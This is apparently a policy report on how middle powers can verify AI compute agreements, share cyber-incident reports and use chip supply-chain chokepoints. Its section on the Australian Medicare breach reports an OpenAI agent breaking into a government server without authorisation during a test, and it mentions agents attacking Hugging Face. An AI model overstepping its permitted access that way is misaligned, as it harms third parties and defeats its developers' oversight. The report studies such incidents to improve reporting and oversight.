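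This design would make it hard to get a forbidden model out over the monitored cables, but it would not stop an operator from training one. The site would also need physical security, because the design does not prevent someone from walking out with a disk or installing a secret transmitter. In mid-2026 it was still a design, but Cankaya and colleagues expect that a few engineers could develop a demonstration device in a few months.

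### Signed records from the hardware

Some AI chips can already use a secret key stored in the chip to sign a record of the software they have loaded. Companies use such features for ordinary cybersecurity. Baker and colleagues think records from the chips could eventually leave less room for error than any other verification method.

Rivals would have trouble trusting these records, however, because China would have to rely on chips designed in America, and the United States on chips from Huawei. A manufacturer or intelligence agency could build in a flaw that lets a chip sign false records, and no software update could repair it after installation. Cankaya and colleagues cite a survey that found no single method of checking chips was good enough against a highly capable attacker. Older chips without secure features might also have to be replaced. Signed records could be useful between allies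 well before rivals were willing to rely on them.

### Re-running a sample of declared work

Inspectors can check an operator's description of a job by running the job again and comparing the results. They need the original code and data, the right kind of chips, and a secure place to do the rerun. This method can expose an operator who reports a training job as customer service. But even without cheating, two runs of the same AI job may give slightly different results, so inspectors have to allow for small differences, which an operator could exploit. Operators might also prepare data or code specially to pass the check, and Baker and colleagues list detecting such fakes as an open research problem.

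Inspectors don't have to repeat every job. Let *f* be the share of declared jobs that are false. The chance that one randomly chosen job is honest is 1 − *f*, so the chance that *n* randomly chosen jobs are all honest is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one false job is therefore:

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If 1% of jobs are false and inspectors re-run 300 chosen at random, the chance of finding at least one false job is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. The total number of jobs hardly matters if it is much larger than the sample, so 300 checks work about as well for a million jobs as for a hundred thousand. Rarer cheating takes more checks. If only 0.1% of jobs are false, 300 checks have about a 26% chance of finding one, and Cankaya and colleagues calculate that it would take 3,200 to reach 96%. When cheating is common, a small sample can be enough. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), a proposal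 for auditing commercial AI services, gives the example of an operator who falsifies 100 of 1,000 blocks of work. Checking ten blocks gives about a 65% chance of finding a falsified one.

The formula assumes that a re-run always exposes a false job. If it does so only half the time and 1% of jobs are false, 300 checks have about a 78% chance of exposing at least one. Inspectors must also choose jobs randomly and unpredictably, and the operator must commit to its records, for example with hashes, before it learns which jobs they will pick.

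If inspectors checked jobs at random, 300 checks would almost certainly miss an enormous training run that was recorded as a single job among a million small ones. Inspectors could instead choose random hours of chip time and check what the chip was doing in each. If a secret run used 1% of the chip time, 300 of these checks would have a 95% chance of finding it.

None of this applies to undeclared sites, because *f* is a share of the declared work. Suppose a country reports accurately on 50 declared data centres but trains a forbidden model at a secret one in a former mine. Inspectors could re-run every declared job without finding anything wrong.

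### Reports from staff

Someone who works on a secret project can report it even if satellite images have not revealed the building. Governments could offer whistleblowers a confidential channel, protection from dismissal or prosecution, and perhaps help resettling abroad. Inspectors could also interview engineers at declared sites and look for inconsistencies between their accounts.

Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to use, because they need no new technology. It is unclear how well they would work, since that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are, and a state can keep the group small or threaten their families. Still, a data centre with tens of thousands of chips needs builders, electricians and suppliers as well as researchers, and any of them might notice something odd. Intelligence agencies already look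 for such informants, though evidence from spies is hard to show to other countries.

Baker and colleagues think that each of their six layers could, once fully developed, give meaningful evidence on its own. For now, they expect that a determined state could get around the technical layers. Koopmanschap and Barten are fairly confident that known sites could be monitored, if only because inspectors could insist on cutting the power when doubts remained. They expect the search for hidden sites to fail first as the limit falls. An agreement that covered only the largest training runs therefore looks the most feasible, but even that would need technology that nobody has tested at full scale.

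### The comparison with nuclear inspection

Politicians often suggest the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as a model. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, did so in September 2026 when he and Finland's president called for an international AI institution, according to Anews. The IAEA, founded in 1957, checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Its inspectors weigh and sample uranium and plutonium and compare the results with the state's records. The agency also has a fairly stable estimate of how much material is dangerous. It treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb.

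AI has no equivalent quantity. The same chips can switch within a day from training a forbidden model to answering customers' questions, and they leave no radioactive traces. Better algorithms also reduce the computing needed for a dangerous capability, so a limit that is sensible today may be too high in two years. AI is easier to monitor in other ways, because only a few companies can make the best chips and a data centre can keep a far more detailed record of its work than a reactor can.

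Even nuclear inspectors have struggled to find hidden sites. IAEA inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared facilities in the 1980s, but the country's secret weapons programme became known only after the Gulf War of 1991. The IAEA then obtained broader rights to information and access in countries that agreed to a new protocol. An AI agency that began by checking declared data centres could also miss hidden ones.

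The comparison also fails on who gets inspected. The IAEA mainly inspects countries without nuclear weapons, while the nuclear powers accept inspection largely by choice. For a long time, the United States and the Soviet Union did not inspect each other either. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), a proposal for new AI institutions, recounts how Soviet objections to inspection held up arms control. The agreements of the early 1970s relied on satellites, seismographs and spies instead. In AI, the two leading countries most need inspecting. An agency that copied the IAEA too closely could end up inspecting data centres in Canada and Japan while the largest training runs went uninspected elsewhere.

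According to the same proposal, an agency of US allies, without China, is the more likely starting point, and Washington could use its chip export controls to encourage countries to join. This arrangement could be useful for a middle power that wants more American chips and is willing to show how it uses them. But it would do little to reassure Washington and Beijing about each other.

### What middle powers could contribute

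Companies in middle powers hold some of the best records of chip production. Two of the three makers of high-bandwidth memory, SK Hynix and Samsung, are South Korean. If each AI chip needs six stacks of memory and the three makers sold 12 million stacks in a year, that would be enough for at most two million chips. Inspectors could compare that limit with the register. ASML's delivery records could help to show where a state might be making chips in secret. The companies would have to disclose information about their customers, so they would probably need a legal duty to disclose it and a promise of confidentiality. The records also would not cover chips that China made with its own memory and machines.

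Middle powers could also host neutral laboratories. Baker and colleagues call for small computing clusters that both sides can physically secure, where inspectors could re-run sensitive work. Chinese and American developers would be reluctant to send their training data to a cluster in the other's country, but both might accept a site in Singapore or Switzerland. The host would have to keep out every intelligence service, including those of friendly countries. It would also need chips, and under the US rule of November 2026 advanced chips for Singapore may require an American licence, so Washington could delay a laboratory meant to be neutral.

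Finding inspectors whom both rivals accept may be harder still. The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust*, a September 2026 commentary, proposes Australia for a leading role. A country with frontier developers might go easy on its own companies or use inspections to steal a competitor's methods. Australia has no such companies to favour and could do little with stolen methods. By this standard, Japan and South Korea are less suitable because they are funding their own models.

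The Lowy Institute concedes that Beijing and Washington would not trust Australia equally, because Australia is an American ally, but it understates the problem. Australia is in the Five Eyes, so China could reasonably suspect that anything an Australian inspector learned would reach the United States. Norway and Britain are in NATO and would face similar suspicion. Teams that mix members from American allies, countries closer to China and states that both powers court might help. Equipment that shows inspectors only hashes or alarms could also help, because inspectors can't pass on secrets they never see.

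Middle powers could also pay for research that the United States and China would be reluctant to share with each other. Bucknall and colleagues consider verification one of the safer subjects for joint work, because methods for checking claims about a model need not improve anyone's models. There is a Cold War precedent in the Joint Verification Experiment, in which American and Soviet scientists worked together on ways to verify nuclear tests. The main danger is that one side could hide a weakness in the shared technology and later use it to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the technology openly and paying people who find flaws. A Norwegian or Canadian programme could do this without asking American and Chinese laboratories to open their own systems to each other.

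### Whether to prepare before the great powers agree

Verification methods take time to develop, and a crisis could make the United States and China want an agreement quickly. If no methods had been tested by then, the two governments would have to choose between a weak agreement and none. Middle powers can do much of the preparation now. Australia, for example, could fit a power meter to a public data centre in Melbourne, run training jobs there and invite researchers to try to hide them, all without another country's permission. This would begin to fill the main gap in Kimpson and colleagues' evidence, and even negative results would be useful.

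The early work is affordable too. Australia has given its AI safety institute A$29.9 million over four years, and a prototype of the network device would need only a small team. According to the Lowy Institute, Australia also has an office that works on nuclear and chemical verification, and 160 data centres where researchers could run trials. It recommends a research programme that brings these together, since neither the office nor the safety institute has a clear mandate for verifying AI agreements. Most other middle powers have done even less. The statement that Britain and Norway signed in November 2026 covers testing and shared computing, but the Cabinet Office's list of areas for cooperation does not mention verifying agreements.

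The argument against a large role for middle powers is mainly that they lack access. The largest training runs take place in American and Chinese data centres, and experience with verification elsewhere would not entitle a middle power to inspect them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would put the United States and China in charge and support their independent efforts to check each other. Other influential states might join the governing council later, but the number of parties is meant to stay small so that the council can act quickly. The United States and China might also distrust technology they had not helped to develop. Daley also warns that verification cannot create an interest in restraint. A country that expects to win a lasting advantage has little reason to accept monitoring, however good the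 equipment is.

The history of the nuclear test ban supports both sides. In 1996 negotiators were stuck because any one country could block the text. Australia took it to the United Nations General Assembly, which adopted it. Australia now hosts 21 of the treaty's monitoring facilities, the third most of any country. But the treaty has never entered into force, partly because the United States and China have not ratified it. Middle powers helped create a worldwide system for detecting nuclear explosions but could not make the great powers accept the ban.

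Middle powers could not verify a US-China agreement by themselves, as sceptics argue, but they could inspect data centres on their own territory. Countries other than the US and China have up to a fifth of the world's AI compute, and Daley acknowledges that a real agreement would need the cooperation of other states that host chips and cloud services. Without it, an American or Chinese company could stay within the agreed limit at home and rent chips in Malaysia or the Emirates for the rest of a training run. Host governments can require registers, meters and inspections at such sites under their own laws, and they can start before the US and China agree on anything.

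## Cooperation on cyber defence and AI incidents

Most countries run the same operating systems, browsers and server programs, so a single flaw can expose a hospital in Nairobi as well as a bank in New York. An organisation with a model such as Anthropic's Mythos can find the flaw and protect itself first, while others keep running the software without knowing about it.

### One flaw from discovery to repair

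Suppose an American bank uses Mythos to find a flaw in a file-transfer program on 1 March. It privately tells the program's maker, and the next day it switches off the affected feature on its own computers. The maker releases a patch on 31 March, and the bank, which has been expecting it, installs it at once. A hospital group in a country without defender access first hears of the flaw that day, checks that the patch won't break anything, and finishes installing it on 7 April.

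The bank was exposed for one day after the discovery, and the hospitals for 37 days. During the first 30 of those days, the hospitals were in danger only if an attacker also found the flaw or heard about it. The last seven days were riskier because attackers can compare the patched program with the old one to see what changed.

AI makes that last week more dangerous. Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said the time between the detection of a flaw and its exploitation had fallen from about two and a half years to about 10 hours, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. Advice from the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the country's cyber and electronic intelligence agency, describes a fall "from days to hours", according to a summary in Digital Watch's *Australia warns of serious frontier AI cyber risks*. The two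 accounts differ greatly on how long exploitation used to take, but both now put it in hours. The US cyber agency, CISA, has cut its patching deadlines to three days, Reuters' *‘Five Eyes’ intelligence alliance warns* (2026) reports.

Countries without defender access still benefit when others find vulnerabilities in widely used software, because its makers send patches to everyone. The lack of access hurts them more with software that only they use, since an American bank, for example, has no reason to search the code of a Norwegian tax system. Britain has used frontier AI on government systems in two pilot schemes, which helped to fix more than 1,000 vulnerabilities, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*.

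Waiting a few months for access can therefore be harmful. The EU agency ENISA did not get Mythos 5 until September, five months after the first Project Glasswing partners began searching their own code with an earlier version.

However, having some organisations in such a programme doesn't protect a whole country. Australia had Glasswing partners by June, but in October it had to take several government websites offline for urgent patching after researchers abroad used AI to find flaws in the programming language PHP (Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026)). An earlier private warning might have let the agencies prepare, even without access to the model.

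### What the attacks of 2017 suggest

In a June 2026 analysis, Chatham House compares the arrival of Mythos with two cyberattacks in 2017. The WannaCry worm disrupted hospitals across England and spread to more than 200,000 computer systems worldwide before a researcher found a way to stop it. A few weeks later, NotPetya, which Chatham House attributes to a Russian-backed group, paralysed companies and governments. Chatham House concludes that countries in a crisis need technical authority, trusted information and private channels to other governments and to companies.

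WannaCry is a stronger argument for warnings and fast repairs than for access to models. Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw it exploited about two months earlier, but many organisations had not installed it, so a better tool for finding flaws would not have helped them much. WannaCry also shows the danger of unequal knowledge. The US National Security Agency had known of the flaw and kept it secret for its own use, until hackers obtained the agency's tools and published them.

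One of the two options Chatham House sees for middle powers is to align with the United States or China, offering an AI company data, energy or preferential treatment in return for access. Chatham House accepts that this has merit, because the next large advance will probably come from one of those two countries, but warns that alignment does not guarantee access in a crisis. The US order of 12 June confirmed this nine days after the analysis was published, by shutting out even close allies.

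Chatham House would prefer middle powers to coordinate instead. They would strengthen the international network of AI safety institutes so that it could share threat information and support cross-border response teams. They would also bargain as a bloc with AI companies, which want customers' trust and have their own reasons to avoid widespread disruption. Switzerland, Singapore and Britain could host emergency backchannels.

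Coordination is limited because governments can only warn each other about flaws that somebody has found, and the best tools for finding them are American. The analysis barely covers this weakness. A group of middle powers would need at least a few members with defender access, and those members would need permission to share what they learned. Most countries will therefore probably want some coordination and some defender access.

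### Which alliances have taken on frontier AI

On 22 June the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes countries warned in a joint statement on frontier AI that assumptions about cyber risk "can become outdated in months, not years", according to CBS News' *AI on pace to bypass cybersecurity systems in months, not years*. They advised organisations to use AI in their own defences, replace old systems and limit access to critical ones. At the time, the US order was blocking the other four countries' access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The agencies' advice was sound but general, and it does not oblige any of the five countries to tell the others about a particular flaw.

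ASD advises Australian government bodies to isolate or replace old systems and prepare for incidents. Britain's security minister, Dan Jarvis, asked AI companies to help build national cyber defences, according to the UK Government. Tech.eu's *AI minister calls on AI frontier labs to ramp up safety* (2026) reports that the National Cyber Security Centre and UK AISI are working on how to respond to incidents involving AI agents.

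The EU already has a network of national incident-response teams, and another for officials who manage large cross-border attacks. Both can deal with attacks that use AI, since their work does not depend on the attacker's tools. But they rely mainly on reports from national authorities and the organisations under attack, and sometimes only the AI developer may know that its agent has broken into a system. ENISA's access to Mythos 5 and NATO's place in Glasswing give both bodies a useful tool, but neither arrangement by itself requires them to warn potential victims, such as a hospital in Tallinn.

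### The Australian Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a server at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending in an internal test that lacked the usual safeguards on its public models. After failing to get non-public data from another health body, the agent turned to Medicare's statistics portal. It found a way to run commands on the server without a password, then read internal files and created a small test file. The breach happened early on 19 June, Australian time, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in parliament.

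The direct harm was small. The agent accessed aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and OpenAI found no evidence that it had opened patient records (Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*). The delay was more worrying, because the flaw was still there when Services Australia confirmed it on 15 September.

| Period | Days | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | 54 | Apparently nobody |
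| 12 August to 10 September | 29 | OpenAI |
| 10 to 19 September | 9 | OpenAI and, after a day and a half, staff at Services Australia |

OpenAI found the breach while reviewing billions of test and training runs for misbehaviour, a search it began after its agents attacked the AI model hosting site Hugging Face in July. The company attributed the gap between August and September to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. It then sent its notice at 2.42 am to a mailbox for tip-offs from the public. Staff saw the email the following afternoon, and the prime minister's office and the national cyber coordinator heard about it nine days after it arrived.

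If OpenAI had been required to report the intrusion within 72 hours of discovering it, Australia would have heard by about 15 August, almost four weeks earlier than it did. This requirement would not have shortened the first 54 days, when OpenAI had not yet noticed the intrusion. To shorten that period, Australia would need to make developers monitor their agents as they run. The last nine days of delay arose inside the Australian government, which could have avoided most of them by giving developers an emergency contact. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, also wanted to know why government systems had missed the intrusion, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

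A reporting duty shared by several countries might have helped sooner. If OpenAI had reported the Hugging Face attack to all of them in July, Australian officials could have started searching their records for similar activity weeks before the email came, though they might still have found nothing. A shared report about Medicare in August could also have prompted other governments to check similar portals.

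### Who would have to report

Britain has not decided who should report AI incidents. On 12 October its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced plans to consider how serious incidents and near misses could be identified and reported, and how legislation might require this. According to ITPro, he called an attack like Australia's "likely, if not inevitable" in Britain.

According to Hansard, the UK government is considering whether to strengthen its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which requires providers of essential services to report harmful incidents to their regulators. In September, the government broadened the test for which incidents they must report, according to *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026). Canada's Bill C-8, introduced in 2025, also puts the reporting duty on operators of critical systems.

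Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, objected that Narayan had offered no timetable and that the duty to report might fall only on victims. Her second point is especially strong because Services Australia did not know about the breach, so a rule for victims would have produced no report until OpenAI's email arrived. A House of Commons committee has also listed the lack of mandatory reporting among ten weaknesses in British safeguards, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*.

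Australia plans to make developers responsible for reporting. On 10 November Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the breach, and the government promised that AI companies would have to report immediately when their models "go rogue", in the words of CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website*. The review recommended only that the government "consider" mandatory reporting with a time limit, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). The government intends to introduce a bill in 2027 but has not said which models it would cover or when it would take effect, according to the law firm Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026).

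Article 55 of the EU's AI Act already requires companies whose models pose systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". The voluntary Code of Practice sets deadlines for a first report, ranging from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms, with five days for a serious cybersecurity breach involving the model.

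These rules probably would not have helped Australia. The Act mostly covers models on the European market, but OpenAI was running an internal test, and the limited harm may not have counted as serious. Even a prompt report would have gone to EU authorities and would not automatically have been shared with the Australian government. A common reporting duty would therefore need to cover internal testing and near misses, and require a named contact in every participating country.

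### Whether governments should share the reports

An incident report can describe a vulnerability that an attacker could still use, and each new recipient makes a leak more likely. Governments could reduce this risk by sending the report in two parts. The first would go quickly to all participants and describe what kind of system an AI agent had entered and what signs to look for. The second would contain the technical details and, until a patch was ready, would go only to the affected organisation, the software's maker and others using the same software.

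Reports can also become public without a leak. A senator's request led the Australian government to table almost 100 pages of emails and texts about the Medicare case, less than three months after OpenAI's first email. Participating governments would need to agree in advance what they can keep confidential. Governments could also keep too much secret. Australia has withheld the full review of the breach, for what Albanese suggested were national security reasons, so other countries can learn less from its mistakes.

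Companies may search less for problems if every discovery exposes them to fines in several countries. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by searching its own records, and a penalty for reporting it could discourage further searches. Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) describes a partial remedy proposed by an Australian parliamentary committee. Under the proposal, regulators could not use the information in certain mandatory reports to impose penalties, but they could still investigate independently and punish what they found.

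That protection would be worth much less if Australia sent the report to a government that had made no such promise. Countries sharing reports would have to offer equivalent protection, and perhaps reserve their heaviest penalties for companies that conceal an incident. Australia is also considering a criminal offence of failing to prevent harm by an AI model. Unless the government defines that offence carefully, lawyers may advise companies to say as little as possible about incidents.

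Dependence on the United States is harder to fix. Britain, Canada and Australia get valuable intelligence through the Five Eyes and will be reluctant to risk losing it by passing American information to Japan or Norway. The main public catalogue of software flaws, the CVE programme, also depends on US government money, which nearly ran out in April 2025. ENISA opened a European database the following month, but such databases help only after somebody has reported a flaw.

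Middle powers have more freedom with incidents on their own territory. Australia can require a developer to report when its agent enters an Australian server, and can decide for itself whether to tell Norway, without relying on American intelligence. Washington could still ask the company to delay the report, as it asked developers to keep new models from UK AISI in September. But the company would have to choose between an informal American request and a legal duty in a country where it wants to do business.

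## What bargaining power the AI supply chain gives smaller states

An AI company may obey an Australian reporting law because it wants Australian customers. A few middle powers have another source of leverage, because their companies make machines and parts that AI developers cannot get elsewhere. A stage of a supply chain is called a chokepoint when it has so few suppliers that one of them can hold up the rest of the chain. Some governments hope to use their chokepoints to secure access to frontier models or a say in how developers build them.

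### From the lithography machine to the data centre

American companies such as Nvidia design most AI chips. Factories print the circuits onto silicon wafers with lithography machines, which project patterns of light. The most advanced chips need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines. For older or less advanced chips, factories can use immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which use light of a longer wavelength. ASML accounts for 90% of shipments of immersion DUV machines, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026). Its only competitor in that market is Nikon of Japan.

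ASML itself relies on single suppliers. The German company Zeiss makes all the mirrors for EUV machines. Trumpf, also German, supplies the laser that turns tin droplets into a source of EUV light, and ASML's American subsidiary Cymer builds the light source in San Diego. Bakolia reports in *ASML Caught in US-China Chip Battle* that ASML produces about 70 EUV machines a year and cannot keep up with demand.

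Chip factories also need very pure silicon, special chemicals and other tools. Japan is strong in chemicals and optics and is home to Tokyo Electron, a major toolmaker. Germany and South Korea purified about 69% of the silicon for China, the largest producer of raw silicon, according to *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* (Liu, 2026).

TSMC in Taiwan manufactures almost all advanced logic chips. An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, which supplies the processor with data quickly enough to keep it busy. Brause and Mulani's *Visions of Sovereign AI* calls this market a Korean duopoly, though the American company Micron also makes such memory. A packaging plant joins the processor and memory into one module. The module then goes into a server in a data centre, which usually belongs to an American company.

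| Stage | Main suppliers | Alternatives today |
|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography machines | ASML (Netherlands), 100% | None |
| Mirrors for EUV machines | Zeiss (Germany), 100% | None |
| Immersion DUV machines | ASML, 90% of shipments | Nikon (Japan) |
| Advanced logic chips | TSMC (Taiwan), almost all | Samsung and Intel, on a much smaller scale |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea) | Micron (United States) |
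| Chipmaking chemicals and other tools | Japanese companies are strong in several products | Depends on the product |

### Energy, minerals, money, data and customers

Countries without a chip industry have other things to offer, such as energy. Chatham House thinks energy could plausibly be the main bottleneck for AI by 2030 and may give middle powers more leverage than any other input. The Gulf states have cheap fossil fuels. Canada, Sweden and Finland have cold climates, so data centres there need less electricity for cooling.

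Energy is useful but not scarce in the way EUV machines are. If Sweden refuses a developer, Finland or Texas may accept it. If electricity ran short worldwide, countries with a surplus could charge more for it, but no single country could hold up the whole industry. A host country has a stronger position once a data centre is running, because the owner cannot easily move it. But if the centre uses American chips, it still depends on Washington for replacements.

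Minerals come closer to being a chokepoint, but China benefits most because it refines most of the world's rare earths. Australia has large deposits and could help others depend less on China, but to do so it needs refineries outside China as well as mines.

Capital is the easiest of these to replace because American developers can raise money at home, though Gulf funds have made themselves welcome by investing very large sums. Japan's factory data is hard to copy and valuable for robotics, but a developer can train a frontier language model without it.

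Market size gives states more leverage over companies that sell AI models than over those that make chipmaking equipment. Brookings notes that large American technology companies have changed their behaviour to keep access to the European market. Europe matters much less as a customer for chipmaking equipment. Casteels (2026) points out in *Why ASML's Semiconductor Monopoly Doesn't Give Europe Strategic Control* that less than 1% of ASML's 2025 revenue came from the European region. Still, most middle powers have a market, and several countries can make theirs more attractive by adopting the same rules or buying together, although they cannot create a second ASML that way.

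### When a chokepoint gives a state bargaining power

A state with a monopoly on part of the AI supply chain can use it to bargain only if the other side cannot find a substitute in time and would feel the loss soon enough to change its decision. The state must also have the legal power to stop the supply and be able to withstand retaliation. Against the United States, ASML gives the Netherlands a strong position on the first condition but a weak one on the other three.

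The best-known alternative to EUV is nanoimprint, which stamps circuits onto the wafer. Canon has worked on it for years but still lacks stamps that keep their tiny features through repeated use. Analysts do not expect nanoimprint to replace EUV soon for the most advanced chips.

Over time, a cut-off gives customers a strong reason to find substitutes. Japan restricted exports of chipmaking chemicals to South Korea in 2019, and South Korea responded by building up its own producers. Western export controls have had a similar effect in China. Chinese suppliers' share of chipmaking-tool sales in their home market rose from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026, according to an estimate in the Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*. CEPA's *From Washington to Veldhoven* reports that several experts put the gap between American and Chinese chipmaking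 equipment in general closer to two years than ten, though China may need longer to match EUV.

A greater weakness of this bargaining power is that it takes effect slowly. If the Netherlands stopped exporting EUV machines, TSMC would go on making chips with the machines it already has. The supply of AI chips would grow more slowly, but data centres would keep their existing chips.

China shows that an industry can keep making AI chips without EUV machines. It has never received one, according to ASML, yet its largest chipmaker, SMIC, makes AI processors for Huawei with DUV machines. The method is expensive because only about 40% of the chips on a wafer are usable, compared with the usual 80%. By one estimate, Chinese factories have at least 340 DUV machines, more than twice as many as at the end of 2023. They have also upgraded older ones to make more advanced chips, according to CNAS's *Dutch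 Export Controls Don’t Go Far Enough on China* (2026).

Withholding maintenance would do damage sooner than withholding new machines. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) reports that without ASML's service, the share of usable chips from Chinese factories would fall within 12 to 18 months. Cutting off a model can work faster. Anthropic's foreign customers lost Fable 5 within hours of the US order in June 2026. In a dispute over access to models, Dutch users could lose access the same day, while American companies might not feel the full effect of Dutch export restrictions for a year or more.

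South Korea could cause shortages faster than the Netherlands could. Every new AI chip needs memory, so if South Korea withheld it, manufacturers would run short as soon as they had used up their stocks. The same applies to Japanese chemicals. But SK Hynix and Samsung would lose income from the first day, and Micron would gain some of their customers.

Export licensing is a national power in the EU, so the Dutch government decides on ASML's exports. Two researchers at Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, argue that Europe gains leverage when Washington needs Dutch help to keep lithography machines from China. Casteels replies that they treat the Netherlands and Europe as one actor, but that Washington prefers to negotiate with one capital at a time.

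The United States also has legal powers over ASML. Its foreign direct product rule (FDPR) covers goods that companies make abroad with American technology or software. ASML also builds EUV machines under a licence from the US Department of Energy, which funded some of the early research. The Dutch can still block an export, because Washington cannot force them to approve it. But Washington can restrict ASML's sales to other countries, and it could withhold the light sources from San Diego, which ASML needs to complete an EUV machine.

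A country can also lose legal control of a chokepoint when a foreign company buys the firm that holds it. Chatham House gives the example of DeepMind, a British AI developer that Google bought in 2014 for over $500 million. It now considers Britain's failure to keep the company a major strategic loss, though the deal looked at the time like a vote of confidence in British AI. It recommends that governments give themselves the power to block such purchases.

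Withstanding retaliation may be the hardest condition for the Netherlands to meet. ASML spent €16 billion on suppliers in 2024, mostly in the Netherlands and the rest of the EU, so many Europeans would lose their jobs if its business were interrupted for long. The United States could also widen the dispute to finance or defence, where the Netherlands depends heavily on it.

### How Washington shaped Dutch export policy

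In 2019 ASML planned to ship an EUV machine to a customer in China. The machine contained too little American technology for Washington to block the sale under the rules of the time, according to *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, a partisan commentary by Amuse on X. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo therefore raised the sale with Dutch prime minister Mark Rutte, and American officials showed the Dutch an intelligence assessment. The Dutch licence lapsed and ASML never shipped the machine. Washington had needed Dutch cooperation to stop the sale, and it then changed its rules so that it would need less.

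In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of its advanced chipmaking equipment to China and asked allies to do the same. The Dutch agreed in January 2023 to limit exports of immersion DUV machines, and from that summer ASML needed Dutch licences to export its most advanced models. In October 2023 Washington claimed authority over exports of two older models to factories that made advanced chips, however little American technology the machines contained. The Dutch took over licensing both models in September 2024 but copied the American wording into their own rules, as tportal's *Nizozemska od SAD-a preuzima kontrolu izvoza strojeva za proizvodnju čipova* reports.

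In *Challenges to Chokepoints*, Dylan uses these negotiations to test whether ASML gave the Netherlands any leverage. Dylan formerly led policy work at UK AISI and interviewed senior former officials from both governments. The post previews a forthcoming paper.

At first sight, the Dutch did well. The United States restricted its own companies first, a step one US official publicly called a "down payment". Dutch controls came months after the agreement, and even then new licences let ASML continue some deliveries until January 2024. China's share of ASML's immersion DUV sales rose from 26% in 2022 to 45% in 2023.

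The interviews suggest that the Netherlands imposed its controls under American pressure. One former US official said it acted "because the United States was forcing them to". The United States would not have restricted its own companies unless it expected to hold back Chinese chipmaking, and the two governments had agreed the timetable for the Dutch controls in advance. When the Americans learned how many chipmaking machines ASML was shipping under the new licences, they objected, and the Dutch revoked the licences for the most advanced models.

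Washington could also have applied the FDPR from the start. One official described it as a "pistol on the table". The former officials said they held back mainly because President Biden wanted to work with allies, and partly because foreign companies might have begun to replace American parts. None of the Americans cited the risk of Dutch retaliation.

This is good evidence that owning a chokepoint did not by itself restrain the United States. It does not show what would have happened if the Dutch had made an explicit threat, because they never made one. The former US officials may also be reluctant to admit that a smaller ally influenced them. But if their account is right, the Netherlands benefited mostly from Biden's attitude to alliances, which a different president might not share, and from a capable team of officials who worked closely with ASML.

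That is one reason the MATCH Act worries the Dutch. The bill, which members of both US parties introduced in April 2026, would tighten controls on sales of chipmaking equipment to China. It would give the Netherlands and Japan 150 days in the Senate version, or 240 in the House version, to adopt matching rules. If they failed, Washington would extend its own controls to any machine with even one American component.

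The Dutch government calls this unacceptable. Its trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the Netherlands "will not simply be told what to do" and would consider countermeasures with the EU. ASML expects China to provide about 20% of its sales in 2026, and its finance chief warned that a complete ban on servicing machines there could reduce revenue by 14–15%.

The EU has been more cautious. Its trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said publicly that allies should agree on export controls. In private, he asked ministers to keep their objections discreet to avoid a backlash from Washington, according to Digi24's *Europa, în fața unui nou conflict comercial cu SUA*, which relays a Politico report. The White House told the Europeans that the bill was Congress's idea.

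By early December, congressional leaders had agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that they had also softened it. Earlier drafts had banned ASML from servicing restricted machines in China, but the new version would allow it with US permission. American officials would also negotiate with allies before imposing controls. European lobbying may have helped, but American toolmakers had their own reasons to oppose the bill, so it is hard to tell whose objections mattered.

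### When a threat is worth making

Suppose a middle power demands guaranteed access to frontier models and threatens to stop its exports if Washington refuses. Let *V* be the value of the access and *p* the chance that Washington agrees. If Washington refuses, the middle power has to carry out its threat at a cost of *C*, which includes lost sales and retaliation. The threat is worth making only if:

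p·V > (1 − p)·C, or equivalently p > C / (V + C)

With invented values of 10 for *V* and 30 for *C*, the chance of success must exceed 30 in 40, or 75%, and few governments could be that confident. Even a successful threat may damage relations or push customers to look for other suppliers. Subtracting 2 for this harm, whatever the outcome, raises the required chance to 80%.

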